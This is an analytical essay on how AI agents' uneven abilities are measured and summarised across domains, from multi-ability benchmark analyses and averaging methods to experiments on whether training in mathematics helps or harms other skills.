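*C*₁ to *C*₄ are the model's abilities, *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the weights that the benchmark gives them, and *D* is its difficulty. As before, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The score from guessing is *g*, which is 0.25 for questions with four options.

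The researchers estimate the abilities, weights and difficulties together, and name each ability based on the benchmarks that depend on it most. Their names for the four abilities are fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and legacy question-answering (older tests that are mostly too easy now).

The researchers also included nine groups of people as test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. Models had overtaken every group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On fluid intelligence, the best models were probably above the average person but still below the experts. A single score can't represent both results, because people do very well on the fluid intelligence puzzles and badly on the science questions, while many models do the opposite. The four-ability version also predicted left-out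 scores much better than a one-ability version.

On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But the science tests mostly reward broad recall, so these scores are weak evidence of which would do better research. The fluid intelligence result dates from the end of August, before GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap between people and models may have closed since.

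A bigger problem is missing data. The average test-taker had about six scores, and only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks was full. Many different sets of abilities could explain so few scores, and repeated runs of the analysis disagreed about what the abilities were. The researchers got agreement by adding two assumptions:

- On every ability, experts are at least as good as less skilled people, and committees are at least as good as their members.
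- Each new model in a family probably improves on the one before.

The first assumption alone wasn't enough, and even with both, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Those four runs put the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence. The legacy ability may only reflect which models were tested on which benchmarks, since no frontier model has a score on the benchmarks that define it most clearly. The axes therefore depend a good deal on the researchers' assumptions, and I would be wary of using them to choose an agent.

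*BenchMIRT*, from the research institute Ai2 (September 2026), applies a similar method to individual questions. It uses results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was for, and it produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Ai2 found the same two each time it repeated the analysis.

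The results are most useful for checking what benchmarks measure. Developers usually group BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, with safety tests, but Ai2 found that scores on it followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. One question concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model that loses track of who did what may get it wrong without any prejudice about age. Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, also followed reasoning more than safety, but they tended to be lower for models that reason better, because the test gives credit for failing to supply the knowledge.

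However, the result depends on the choice of tests. Ai2 used six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, and found two dimensions, reasoning and safety. Tests of law or image-reading might have added a third. The ADeLe Team points out that earlier studies of language models found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and tests they used.

### Domains from kinds of work

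A firm that wants an agent for a particular job may not care which abilities produce its performance. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose four kinds of work for which developers were already building agents: web navigation, software engineering, scientific research and customer service. They tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks, using more than one scaffold for some benchmarks and more than one reasoning setting for some models. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each.

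Before this, it was hard to compare models across these benchmarks because only two of the nine had results for four or more of the models on the same scaffold.

The best scaffold depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a leaderboard that used only one scaffold would have favoured one company. Costs varied even more than scores. Testing Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577 and testing GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

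Scaffolds written for one benchmark usually beat a general-purpose scaffold. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a short version of the coding test SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. A profile that uses a different specialised scaffold for each domain describes several agents, so a buyer who wants one agent for everything can't get all of those scores. A profile built with one general scaffold describes a single agent but understates what the model could do in each domain.

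Higher reasoning settings didn't reliably improve accuracy, which stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. The models tested were from 2025, and the result may not hold for newer ones, since GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended strongly on its reasoning setting.

Realistic tasks don't guarantee construct validity either. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results for one customer-service scaffold after discovering that the scaffold contained examples from the test. On three of the benchmarks, agents ran into obstacles such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in about 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those failures may therefore reflect the test's software more than the agent's ability.

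The main weakness of choosing domains by kind of work is that the labels are much broader than the tests. Customer service, for example, is tested by a single benchmark about an airline. It is also hard to tell from a score for one job why an agent failed or how it would do at another.

The scores are also raw percentages, which can't be compared directly between domains of unequal difficulty. GPT-5's 30% on ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, doesn't show that science is its weak point. Human percentiles or ADeLe's levels would give evaluators a common scale.

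### Whether the choice of domains is arbitrary

An obvious objection to all these profiles is that somebody chose the domains and could have chosen others. The lists from psychology and from ADeLe do treat the same abilities quite differently:

| Ability | *A Definition of AGI* | DeepMind's framework | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One of ten domains | Measured separately from the ten faculties | No scale |
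| Understanding other minds | Part of reasoning | Part of social cognition | A scale of its own |
| Mathematics | One of ten domains | No faculty of its own | Split between reasoning and knowledge |
| Understanding images | Part of visual processing | Part of perception | Left out |

How evaluators divide up abilities may not matter much for prediction. In a preprint of the ADeLe paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that 11 broad dimensions, or even 6 specific ones, predicted success about as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team likewise thinks the initial choice of list isn't very important, as long as someone tests how well it predicts and explains results. The published paper, however, reports that no shorter or alternative list came close to the full one in predictive or explanatory power. These claims are hard to fully reconcile, but they all imply that evidence can settle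 the choice, which is a good answer to the objection that one list is as good as another.

Omissions are more serious, because testing a profile's predictions checks only the abilities that the test questions cover. ADeLe's scales are limited to text, so they would not reveal agent B's score of 5 in reading scans. Visual processing in *A Definition of AGI* and perception in DeepMind's framework should both reveal it if the assessors include scanned documents in the tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has no domain for processing documents. An analysis of patterns in scores would also miss the weakness if every model shared it.

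A profile can even create a blind spot. Suppose a hotel chain needs an agent that handles at least 85% of its customers' requests correctly (*m* = 85). If the chain knows only that an agent averages 80 overall, it probably won't buy it. If it sees a profile with 90 for customer service, it may buy the agent, even though that score comes entirely from airline bookings and the agent would handle only 50% of hotel guests' requests correctly (*s* = 50). The profile has raised the chain's expectation (*e*) from 80 to 90, which turns hotel requests into a blind spot.

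Evaluators can reduce this risk by naming each domain after what they tested, in this case airline support, and by listing the work they left out. Kapoor and colleagues do some of this by noting that their four domains don't include cybersecurity or retail.

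## How to summarise an uneven profile

Few people will compare eighteen scores for each of a dozen agents, so somebody usually condenses each profile into one or two figures. Most often they use the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, which hides agent B's score of 5 in reading scans. Other summaries are more sensitive to a weak domain, and they differ in how much strengths in other domains can offset it.

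### One family of averages

Four common summaries belong to a family that mathematicians call power means. For *n* domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. Setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the scores' product. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

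Agent A scores 80 in all five domains, so every member of the family gives it 80. B scores 100 in three domains, 95 in spreadsheets and 5 in scans:

| Summary | *p* | A | B | B with 10 in scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 80 | 54 | 62 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 80 | 21 | 36 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 80 | 5 | 10 |

The last column shows how much each summary rewards B's developer for improving the weak domain. The arithmetic mean counts a point the same in every domain. The geometric mean initially counts a point in scans 20 times as much as a point in coding, and the harmonic mean counts it 400 times as much. The minimum gives credit only for improving the weakest domain, which is why *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make long videos, uses a geometric mean instead.

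The choice of summary depends on how the work is organised. The arithmetic mean suits separate tasks spread evenly over the domains, where it equals the success rate. The geometric mean suits the five-step job, in which every step must succeed. If the steps are independent, each agent's completion rate (33% for A and 5% for B) is its geometric mean raised to the fifth power.

The harmonic mean is the share of attempts that succeed if the agent can retry each step until it works, each try is independent, and a reliable check shows when it has succeeded. B then needs 20 attempts on average to read a scan and about 24 for the whole job, of which five succeed, or 21%. The minimum is the highest completion rate an agent could reach on a job that requires every domain.

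The choice among the three means often has little effect on how models rank. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on long texts and took the harmonic mean of three category scores. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model more than three places, while switching to the minimum moved one model seven places. (The paper gives the harmonic mean of 90, 90 and 30 as 50.6, but it is 54.) The choice mattered more in *PRISM-VLM* (2026), which covers 42 small models that process images and text. Its arithmetic and harmonic rankings are similar overall but differ by up to ten places for individual models.

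A harmonic mean of category scores can also hide a weakness within a category if an earlier step has averaged it away. Over texts of up to a million tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 98 at learning from examples in its prompt and 31 at finding the passages needed to answer questions. Huang and colleagues put both abilities in the same category and take an arithmetic mean within it, so the 98 offsets the 31 before the harmonic mean is calculated, and the final score penalises only unevenness between categories.

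### A score for coherence

Any single value of *p* is open to dispute, so Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averages the results over all values from −1 to 1. Fourati calls this a measure of coherence, and applies it to the ten domain scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 from *A Definition of AGI*. (Fourati gives GPT-5 an average of 58, where Hendrycks and colleagues now have 57.)

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence |
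|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The drop from 58 to 24 is weaker evidence that GPT-5 is badly unbalanced than it appears, because the coherence score depends heavily on the value used to replace a zero. GPT-5 scores zero in storing long-term memories, and a single zero would reduce the geometric and harmonic means to zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces any zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks.

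Raising the floor to 1%, a 10,000-fold increase, multiplies the geometric mean of the ten domains by 10,000^(1/10), or about 2.5, from 16 to about 39. The coherence score rises from 24 to about 36. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI, has a floor of one in a billion. With that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 8.

Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence that a test can detect. By that standard, a floor of one in a million is far too low, because an agent would have to fail about three million independent tasks in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that its success rate is no higher than that.

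The same problem affects comparisons over time. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 1%, its arithmetic mean would rise by 0.1 points and its coherence by about 12 points. A further rise from 1% to 30% would add only about 19 points to its coherence. Fourati uses the full rise from 0 to 30% to show that modest improvements in the weakest domain can yield large gains in coherence, but more than a third of that gain comes from the first percentage point.

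Fourati also argues that 24 is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak support because percentages on different tests don't share a scale, and GPT-5 could have scored close to 58% on an easier set of puzzles.

A second example uses 17 benchmarks that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3 Pro and three other models, all now well behind the frontier. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). Its geometric mean is lower mainly because it scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, while Sonnet scored 36.2%. The geometric mean therefore reflects a difference that would matter to anyone who wants an agent to operate a computer.

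The harmonic mean is less helpful. GPT-5.1 scored 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, and this one result makes up nearly two-thirds of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate its mean. Sonnet scored only 1.6%, so both models did badly mainly because the problems were hard. Summaries that give extra weight to low scores need domains of comparable difficulty, or they mostly reflect the hardest test.

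### The jaggedness index

One way to put domains on a common scale is to compare each score with people's scores on the same test. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, do this in three steps:

1. For each task, subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person.
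2. Limit *z* to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate.
3. Take the standard deviation of the limited values. This is the jaggedness index, *J*:

*J* = √(Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² / *N*)

where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average of the limited values. They illustrate the method with two Gemini models on a mathematics contest with 15 questions (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1):

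| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.25 |
| Puzzle score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| *z* in mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| *z* in puzzles | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average *z* | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two values of *z*. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved more at puzzles than at mathematics.

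The index measures only how even a model's abilities are. A model that scored 2.74 in mathematics and 41.4% on the puzzles would be one standard deviation below the human average in both, so its index would be zero, the best possible score. A model with full marks on both tests would have *z* values of 2.50 and 1.57 and a worse index of 0.47. The index should therefore be reported with the average *z*. Even then, a system above the upper limit on every task would get an index of zero, however uneven its abilities were.

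The two human averages also come from different groups. Students must reach a cutoff in an earlier contest to sit the AIME, as Areteem's *AIME Cutoffs and AMC 10/12 Awards* explains. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024), the source of the puzzle average, tested 1,729 people without any such requirement. If the models were compared with ordinary adults in mathematics, both Gemini models would probably reach the limit of 3, and their indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

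The index also depends on the human average, which is uncertain. LeGris and Vong estimate that the true average on these puzzles is between 55.9% and 68.9%. Over that range, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index varies from about 1.3 to 1.6. Morris and colleagues intend the example only as an illustration, and a profile with more tasks would depend less on any one baseline.

A system with a lower index isn't necessarily safer. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system might lack the common sense to use its strengths safely, but might also be less able to carry out complex plans without human help. They also expect uneven systems to be more likely to complement workers, and even systems to be more likely to replace them. These are hypotheses. A regulator can learn little from an index of 0.91 without seeing the profile behind it.

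### Whether people are the right yardstick

A short online essay, *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)*, objects to treating the human pattern of abilities as the standard for generality. It argues that employers divided work into jobs that suit people because only people were available to do it. An agent may do badly in such a job because the role and its tools don't suit it, even if it lacks no general ability. Once agents outnumber people, firms may design jobs around agents, and human abilities could then look uneven.

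A commenter replies that generality can be tested objectively. For example, language models can't maintain and reproduce human civilisation without people, as people can without the models. Nor could agents build a one-gigawatt power plant on their own, as people could, even with robots to do the physical work. According to a further reply, some difference in generality exists, but it looks larger than it is because people have had millennia to develop tools and institutions that suit them, while agents have had about two years. Better scaffolds could reduce many of the agents' typical failures, such as poor vision and repeating an approach that hasn't worked.

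Agents' abilities have grown quickly, so particular claims about what they can't build may not last. For someone choosing an agent now, a large departure from the human pattern is still a useful warning of possible blind spots, because people often base their expectations of an agent on what a human colleague could do. But the human pattern doesn't determine how good an agent has to be at a particular job. A firm that designs a workflow around an agent should test the agent on that workflow, whether or not its abilities resemble a person's.

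### Weights and repeated tests

Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally to favour breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025) replies in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights are themselves a strong claim. For example, a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that stores nothing between sessions can't build on its experience.

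Reynolds describes general intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster", meaning a set of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working together under stress. An ability should therefore count for more if others depend on it. Reynolds bases 60 to 90% of each ability's weight on how closely the ability tracks the general factor in human test scores, and the rest on a judgement about which abilities depend on which.

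Reynolds gives these weights as an example:

| Domain | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14% |
| General knowledge; mathematics | 13% each |
| Working memory; reading and writing | 12% each |
| Visual processing; auditory processing | 8% each |
| Storing long-term memories; retrieving them | 7% each |
| Speed | 6% |

These weights undercut the argument for them, because storing memories gets 7%, less than the 10% it has under equal weights. GPT-5, which scores zero in that domain, would go up from 57 to about 64, and a system with full marks in everything else would score 93 instead of 90. Reynolds presents the numbers as a starting point, and a developer could give memory more weight. But changing the weights won't disqualify a system for lacking memory, because any weighted arithmetic mean lets other abilities make up for the missing one. Even if memory counted for 30%, a system without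 it could still score 70.

Reynolds's second complaint is that evaluators test a system once. A model might get 70% on reasoning problems and only 30% on similar ones in a new session a day later. If its weights haven't changed, the delay itself can't have caused the drop. More likely, the first score depended on something in the earlier session, such as worked examples still in its context. Reynolds proposes three checks:

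- Test the domains again after delays, with rephrased questions or with fewer tools, and see whether the profile keeps its shape.
- Teach the system new material, then test it in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days.
- Give it five attempts at a hard task, with feedback, and see whether it makes fewer errors.

Each check produces a score from 0 to 1, and Reynolds combines them with a geometric mean. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.55, compared with 0.67 under an arithmetic mean.

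The first check has a technical weakness: it measures shape by the correlation between the old and new domain scores. If every score falls by half, the correlation is still perfect, so Reynolds would also report the change in level. But the correlation can't be calculated for agent A, because it scores 80 in every domain. If an agent's scores are nearly even, small random changes could reorder the domains and make a stable profile look unstable.

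Reynolds hasn't yet applied these checks to real systems, but says the stability scores would add nothing if systems with similar totals and very different stability performed equally well in use.

### Minimum scores

A buyer can set a minimum score for each domain instead of choosing an average, and reject any agent that falls below one. One reason to consider this is Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would be functionally impaired. They recommend publishing the profile alongside the total, but the buyer still has to decide what the minimum scores should be.

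No average makes that decision well. The table shows the lowest domain score that could lie behind a summary of 80, if the agent has full marks in as many other domains as necessary:

| Summary of 80 | Five domains | Ten domains |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 33 | 11 |
| Harmonic mean | 44 | 29 |
| Minimum | 80 | 80 |

The geometric and harmonic means give some protection against a weak domain, but less as the number of domains grows. Only the minimum rules one out completely, but it applies the same standard to every domain. A firm that sets separate requirements could instead demand 95% in reading scans, 70% in writing, and nothing in coding if it has no coding work. It could also use different measures in different domains, as the Ontario lawyers did when they limited both the rate of defective memos and the number of dead citations. It wouldn't have to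 decide how many points in writing are worth a point in reading scans.

Minimum scores ignore everything above the line, so an agent that barely passes looks as good as one with full marks. They are also sensitive to chance, and the lowest score in a long profile is often low because of bad luck. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80% in every domain, the requirement is 75%, and the test has 100 independent tasks per domain. The agent has about a 9% chance of falling short in any one domain, a 37% chance of falling short in at least one of five domains, and an 84% chance of falling short in at least one of twenty.

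Using more tasks in the domains that matter most would reduce these false alarms, and so would retesting any domain where the agent narrowly misses the line. A buyer who is more worried about accepting a bad agent can require confidence that the true rate is above the line, but will then reject more good agents unless the test is larger.

Requirements and averages work best in sequence. The buyer first rejects any agent that fails a requirement, then ranks the rest by an arithmetic mean weighted by the firm's own mix of work. If a firm handles scans and requires a score of at least 70 in all five domains, it rejects B and keeps A. If it never handles scans and drops the requirement for them, both agents pass and B ranks first.

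## What training in one domain does to the others

Suppose agent B's developer tries to raise its score of 5 in reading scans by training it on thousands of scanned documents. B might get worse at coding or writing as a result, and people often call this a trade-off between domains. They use the word for three different claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence that would support it |
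|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A gain in one domain always costs something in another | Losses elsewhere under every training method, however large the budget |
| Budget | Domains have to share a fixed amount of data, computing power or model size | Losses when another domain takes a larger share of a fixed total, which shrink when the total grows |
| Method | Some ways of training damage older skills | Different losses from two methods that start with the same model and produce the same gain |

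The necessity claim is the easiest to refute, because a single training run that improves one domain without harming any other would disprove it, although testers can confirm only that the run harmed none of the domains they tested. If the necessity claim is true, B's developer has to choose between scans and everything else. If only the budget claim is true, more money would help, and if only the method claim is true, a different kind of training would help.

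### How domains affect each other

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, and different domains use many of the same ones. Training changes them in small steps. Let *g* be the gradient for mathematics, a list that shows how fast the model's error in mathematics rises as each parameter increases, and let *h* be the same list for coding. A step of training in mathematics subtracts η*g* from the parameters, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small,

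change in coding error ≈ −η(*g* · *h*)

where *g* · *h* means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. If this product is positive, coding improves along with mathematics. That is transfer, and one would expect it when both domains draw on the same skill, such as checking each step of an argument. If the product is negative, training in mathematics makes coding worse, which is interference.

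If a model has only two parameters, and *g* is (1, 2) and *h* is (1, −2), then *g* · *h* is −3. A training step on mathematics alone lowers the error in mathematics by 5η and raises the error in coding by 3η. A step that subtracts both gradients lowers both errors by 2η, so mathematics improves less than half as fast as it does when trained alone.

Forgetting is what happens when interference continues for many steps and the training data contain no coding to correct it.

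This arithmetic also shows why the necessity claim is so strong. With two domains, some small step improves both unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of the gradients is zero. A model that has run out of capacity could reach that point, but that would support the budget claim, since a larger model would have more capacity.

The formula covers only one step. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) studies how updates from different domains interact over a whole training run. Methods that compare gradients within a single step can miss these interactions.

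### Mathematics alone, taught in two ways

Developers have two main ways to teach a pretrained model a domain. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that a person or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains, and those trained by imitation transferred less than those trained by reinforcement learning. But the models also differed in size, design and data, so the team ran a controlled experiment.

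The researchers started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had only been pretrained, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions, after removing those with wrong final answers. They trained another with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer.

| Average score on four tests | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
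|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding and science | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning average in the second row, but the four scores average 51.0.)

The two methods produced similar gains in mathematics but opposite effects on the tasks that need little reasoning, which is good evidence for the method claim. The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on all 12 tests, which is also evidence against the necessity claim.

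Here too, the averages hide large differences between tests. Nearly all of the gain from imitation in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6, while coding fell from 29.7 to 21.9. Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain elsewhere by the average relative gain in mathematics. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without long reasoning, got +741.5% for other reasoning even though it got worse on two of the four tests, because its planning score rose more than sixfold and outweighed its other results.

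A later experiment makes reinforcement learning look less safe. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the earlier study's mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Imitation made Gemma worse in every domain outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. The demonstrations came from another Qwen model, which probably made them easier for Qwen to learn from. The damage therefore depends on the model and the data as well as the method.

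### Whether a gain always has a cost

Other experiments found gains without measurable losses. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by imitation in many domains, then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning, each in one domain. The copy trained in mathematics improved on all nine benchmarks, which cover mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, though its tool-use score rose only from 50.1 to 50.3.

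Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon-H1R*, compared several courses of reinforcement learning for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They ran each one until the scores stopped improving and reported the best results:

| Reinforcement learning in | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 79.6 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics | 83.1 | 68.6 | 61.3 |
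| Coding | 79.2 | 70.8 | 59.7 |
| Science | 77.7 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics, then coding | 82.1 | 69.6 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics and coding mixed | 79.7 | 67.1 | 61.4 |

Training in mathematics raised all three scores. Training in coding gave the best coding score and slightly lowered the other two, though differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance. Training in science, where a language model graded the answers, lowered mathematics by 1.9 points and hardly improved science. The team trained the final model on mathematics alone because adding a coding stage lowered its average on a wider set of benchmarks.

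These results are enough to reject the necessity claim, at least for the domains tested, but they don't show that training in mathematics is a good way to improve everything else. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics alone. The models got better at both easy and hard mathematics, but their scores in coding and science barely moved, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. If a single ability governed all these tests, as in the "deep" reading of benchmark scores, we would expect more of the gain to carry over.

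*CARE-RL* (2026) reports similarly small effects on other domains. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, one each on mathematics, chat and instruction following. Each copy gained 7 to 10 points in its own domain, while its average score in the other two changed by between −1.0 and +0.1 points.

### Lost skills and lost formats

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Base on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, separately and in combination:

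| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |

Several runs raised all three averages, which again counts against the necessity claim. Training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered the coding average by 22.6 points, although mathematics alone had lowered it by only 3.2 and puzzles alone had raised it. When the team added code to that mixture, the model scored 49.8 in mathematics and 49.7 in puzzles. Its overall average implies a coding score of about 73.6, so including code prevented the loss. Puzzle scores were highest when the model trained on puzzles alone, and adding other domains lowered them by about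 7 to 12 points.

Some of these changes probably reflect the form of the model's answers more than its skill. Training on code raised the base model's score on one puzzle test from 0.3% to 31%. But a version already trained to follow instructions started at 31.5% on the same test. Training on code raised that score only to 32.1%, and training on mathematics lowered it to between 25% and 30%. Most likely, the base model was learning to present its answers in a form the grader could read. The small loss after training on mathematics also fits the decline that Tan and colleagues saw in puzzles.

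Apparent losses can have the same cause. After the base model was trained on one type of puzzle, its score on MBPP, a coding test, fell from 64.8 to 51.8 with the prompt format used in training. The model scored 64.4 with a second format and 3.0 with a third. A developer can fix this kind of loss by changing the prompt, but an evaluator who tested only one format would count it as forgetting.

The results also depend on what counts as mathematics. Training on varied mathematics problems raised the base model's score on another coding test, HumanEval, from 70.1 to 82.0. Training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, lowered the score to 23.8. Saying that "mathematics" helps or hurts coding is therefore too coarse, just as the Ontario lawyers could learn little from a single score for law.

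### Sharing a fixed budget

A test of the budget claim has to hold the total fixed. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this for pretraining in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, using a collection of about 10 trillion tokens in seven domains. They trained models from scratch on the full collection, on a version without program code and on a version without mathematics. They replaced each removed domain with proportionally more text from the others. The version without code left out only standalone code and kept text that mixes code with explanations.

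| Domain included | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Code | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +0.4% |
| Code | Harder mathematics (MATH) | −22.6% |
| Code | Olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench) | −47.2% |
| Mathematics | Competitive programming (CodeForces) | +37.1% |
| Mathematics | Reasoning about code (CruxEval) | −17.3% |
| Mathematics | Common sense (HellaSwag) | −2.9% |

Including code lowered mathematics scores by 14.4% on average. The reported changes appear to be relative, so a fall from 20 to 10 would count as −50%. The same pattern appeared in models of several sizes and designs.

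This is the best evidence here for the budget claim, but it doesn't show that code damages mathematical skill. Suppose code makes up 20% of the tokens and mathematics 10%. Without the code, mathematics would grow to 12.5% of the total, so the model would train on a quarter more of it. That alone might explain the higher scores. Testing whether code itself does harm would require keeping all the mathematics and adding the code on top. The large gain in competitive programming is easier to interpret, because mathematics helped there even though it took up tokens that could have gone to more code.

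How much training in one domain lowers scores in another also depends on the quality of the data. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the amount of mathematics constant but replaced some of it with texts that set out their reasoning in explicit steps. They found these texts with a simple classifier they had trained to recognise code. Mathematics scores rose by 17.6% on average, while coding scores fell by only about 1%. Scores in school mathematics fell by 6.3%, perhaps because easy problems don't need so much structure.

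In post-training, having several domains share a training budget can even help. *To Mix or To Merge* compares 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a mix of five domains with five separate runs of 200 steps each. The mixed training scored 4.15 points higher on average across nine benchmarks. With more training, the coding specialist still kept a small lead in its own domain, scoring 65.0 on one coding test to the mixed model's 63.2.

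Mixing domains doesn't always work well. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 90% mathematics and 10% chat lagged behind one trained on mathematics alone. In the Falcon-H1R experiment, the mixed run scored 79.7 in mathematics and the mathematics-only run scored 83.1. Since that team trained until the scores stopped improving, interference seems a more likely explanation than a shortage of mathematics problems.

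### Practising the old material

The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to keep some old material in the training data. John Graham Reynolds tested this in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025), using Flan-T5-Base, a small model that was already old. The mathematical task was solving simple equations for one unknown, and the general task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

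| Mathematics : language examples | Accuracy in mathematics | Accuracy in language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mathematics only | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 15 : 1 | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 1 : 1 | 12.0% | 86.2% |

Training on a mix of mathematics and language examples preserved the language skill without reducing mathematics performance. With 15 mathematics examples for each language example, the mix required only about 7% more training examples.

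However, the model has only 250 million parameters and still got seven in eight equations wrong, so it may have been too small to improve further at mathematics however it was trained. A version three times the size, trained on more of the same equations, reached 90.8%. Reynolds ran each experiment once and measured general skill on the same task the model had been practising, so the result doesn't show whether other skills survived. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so a model that scores 16.5% has probably stopped giving valid answers, which again suggests a problem with format.

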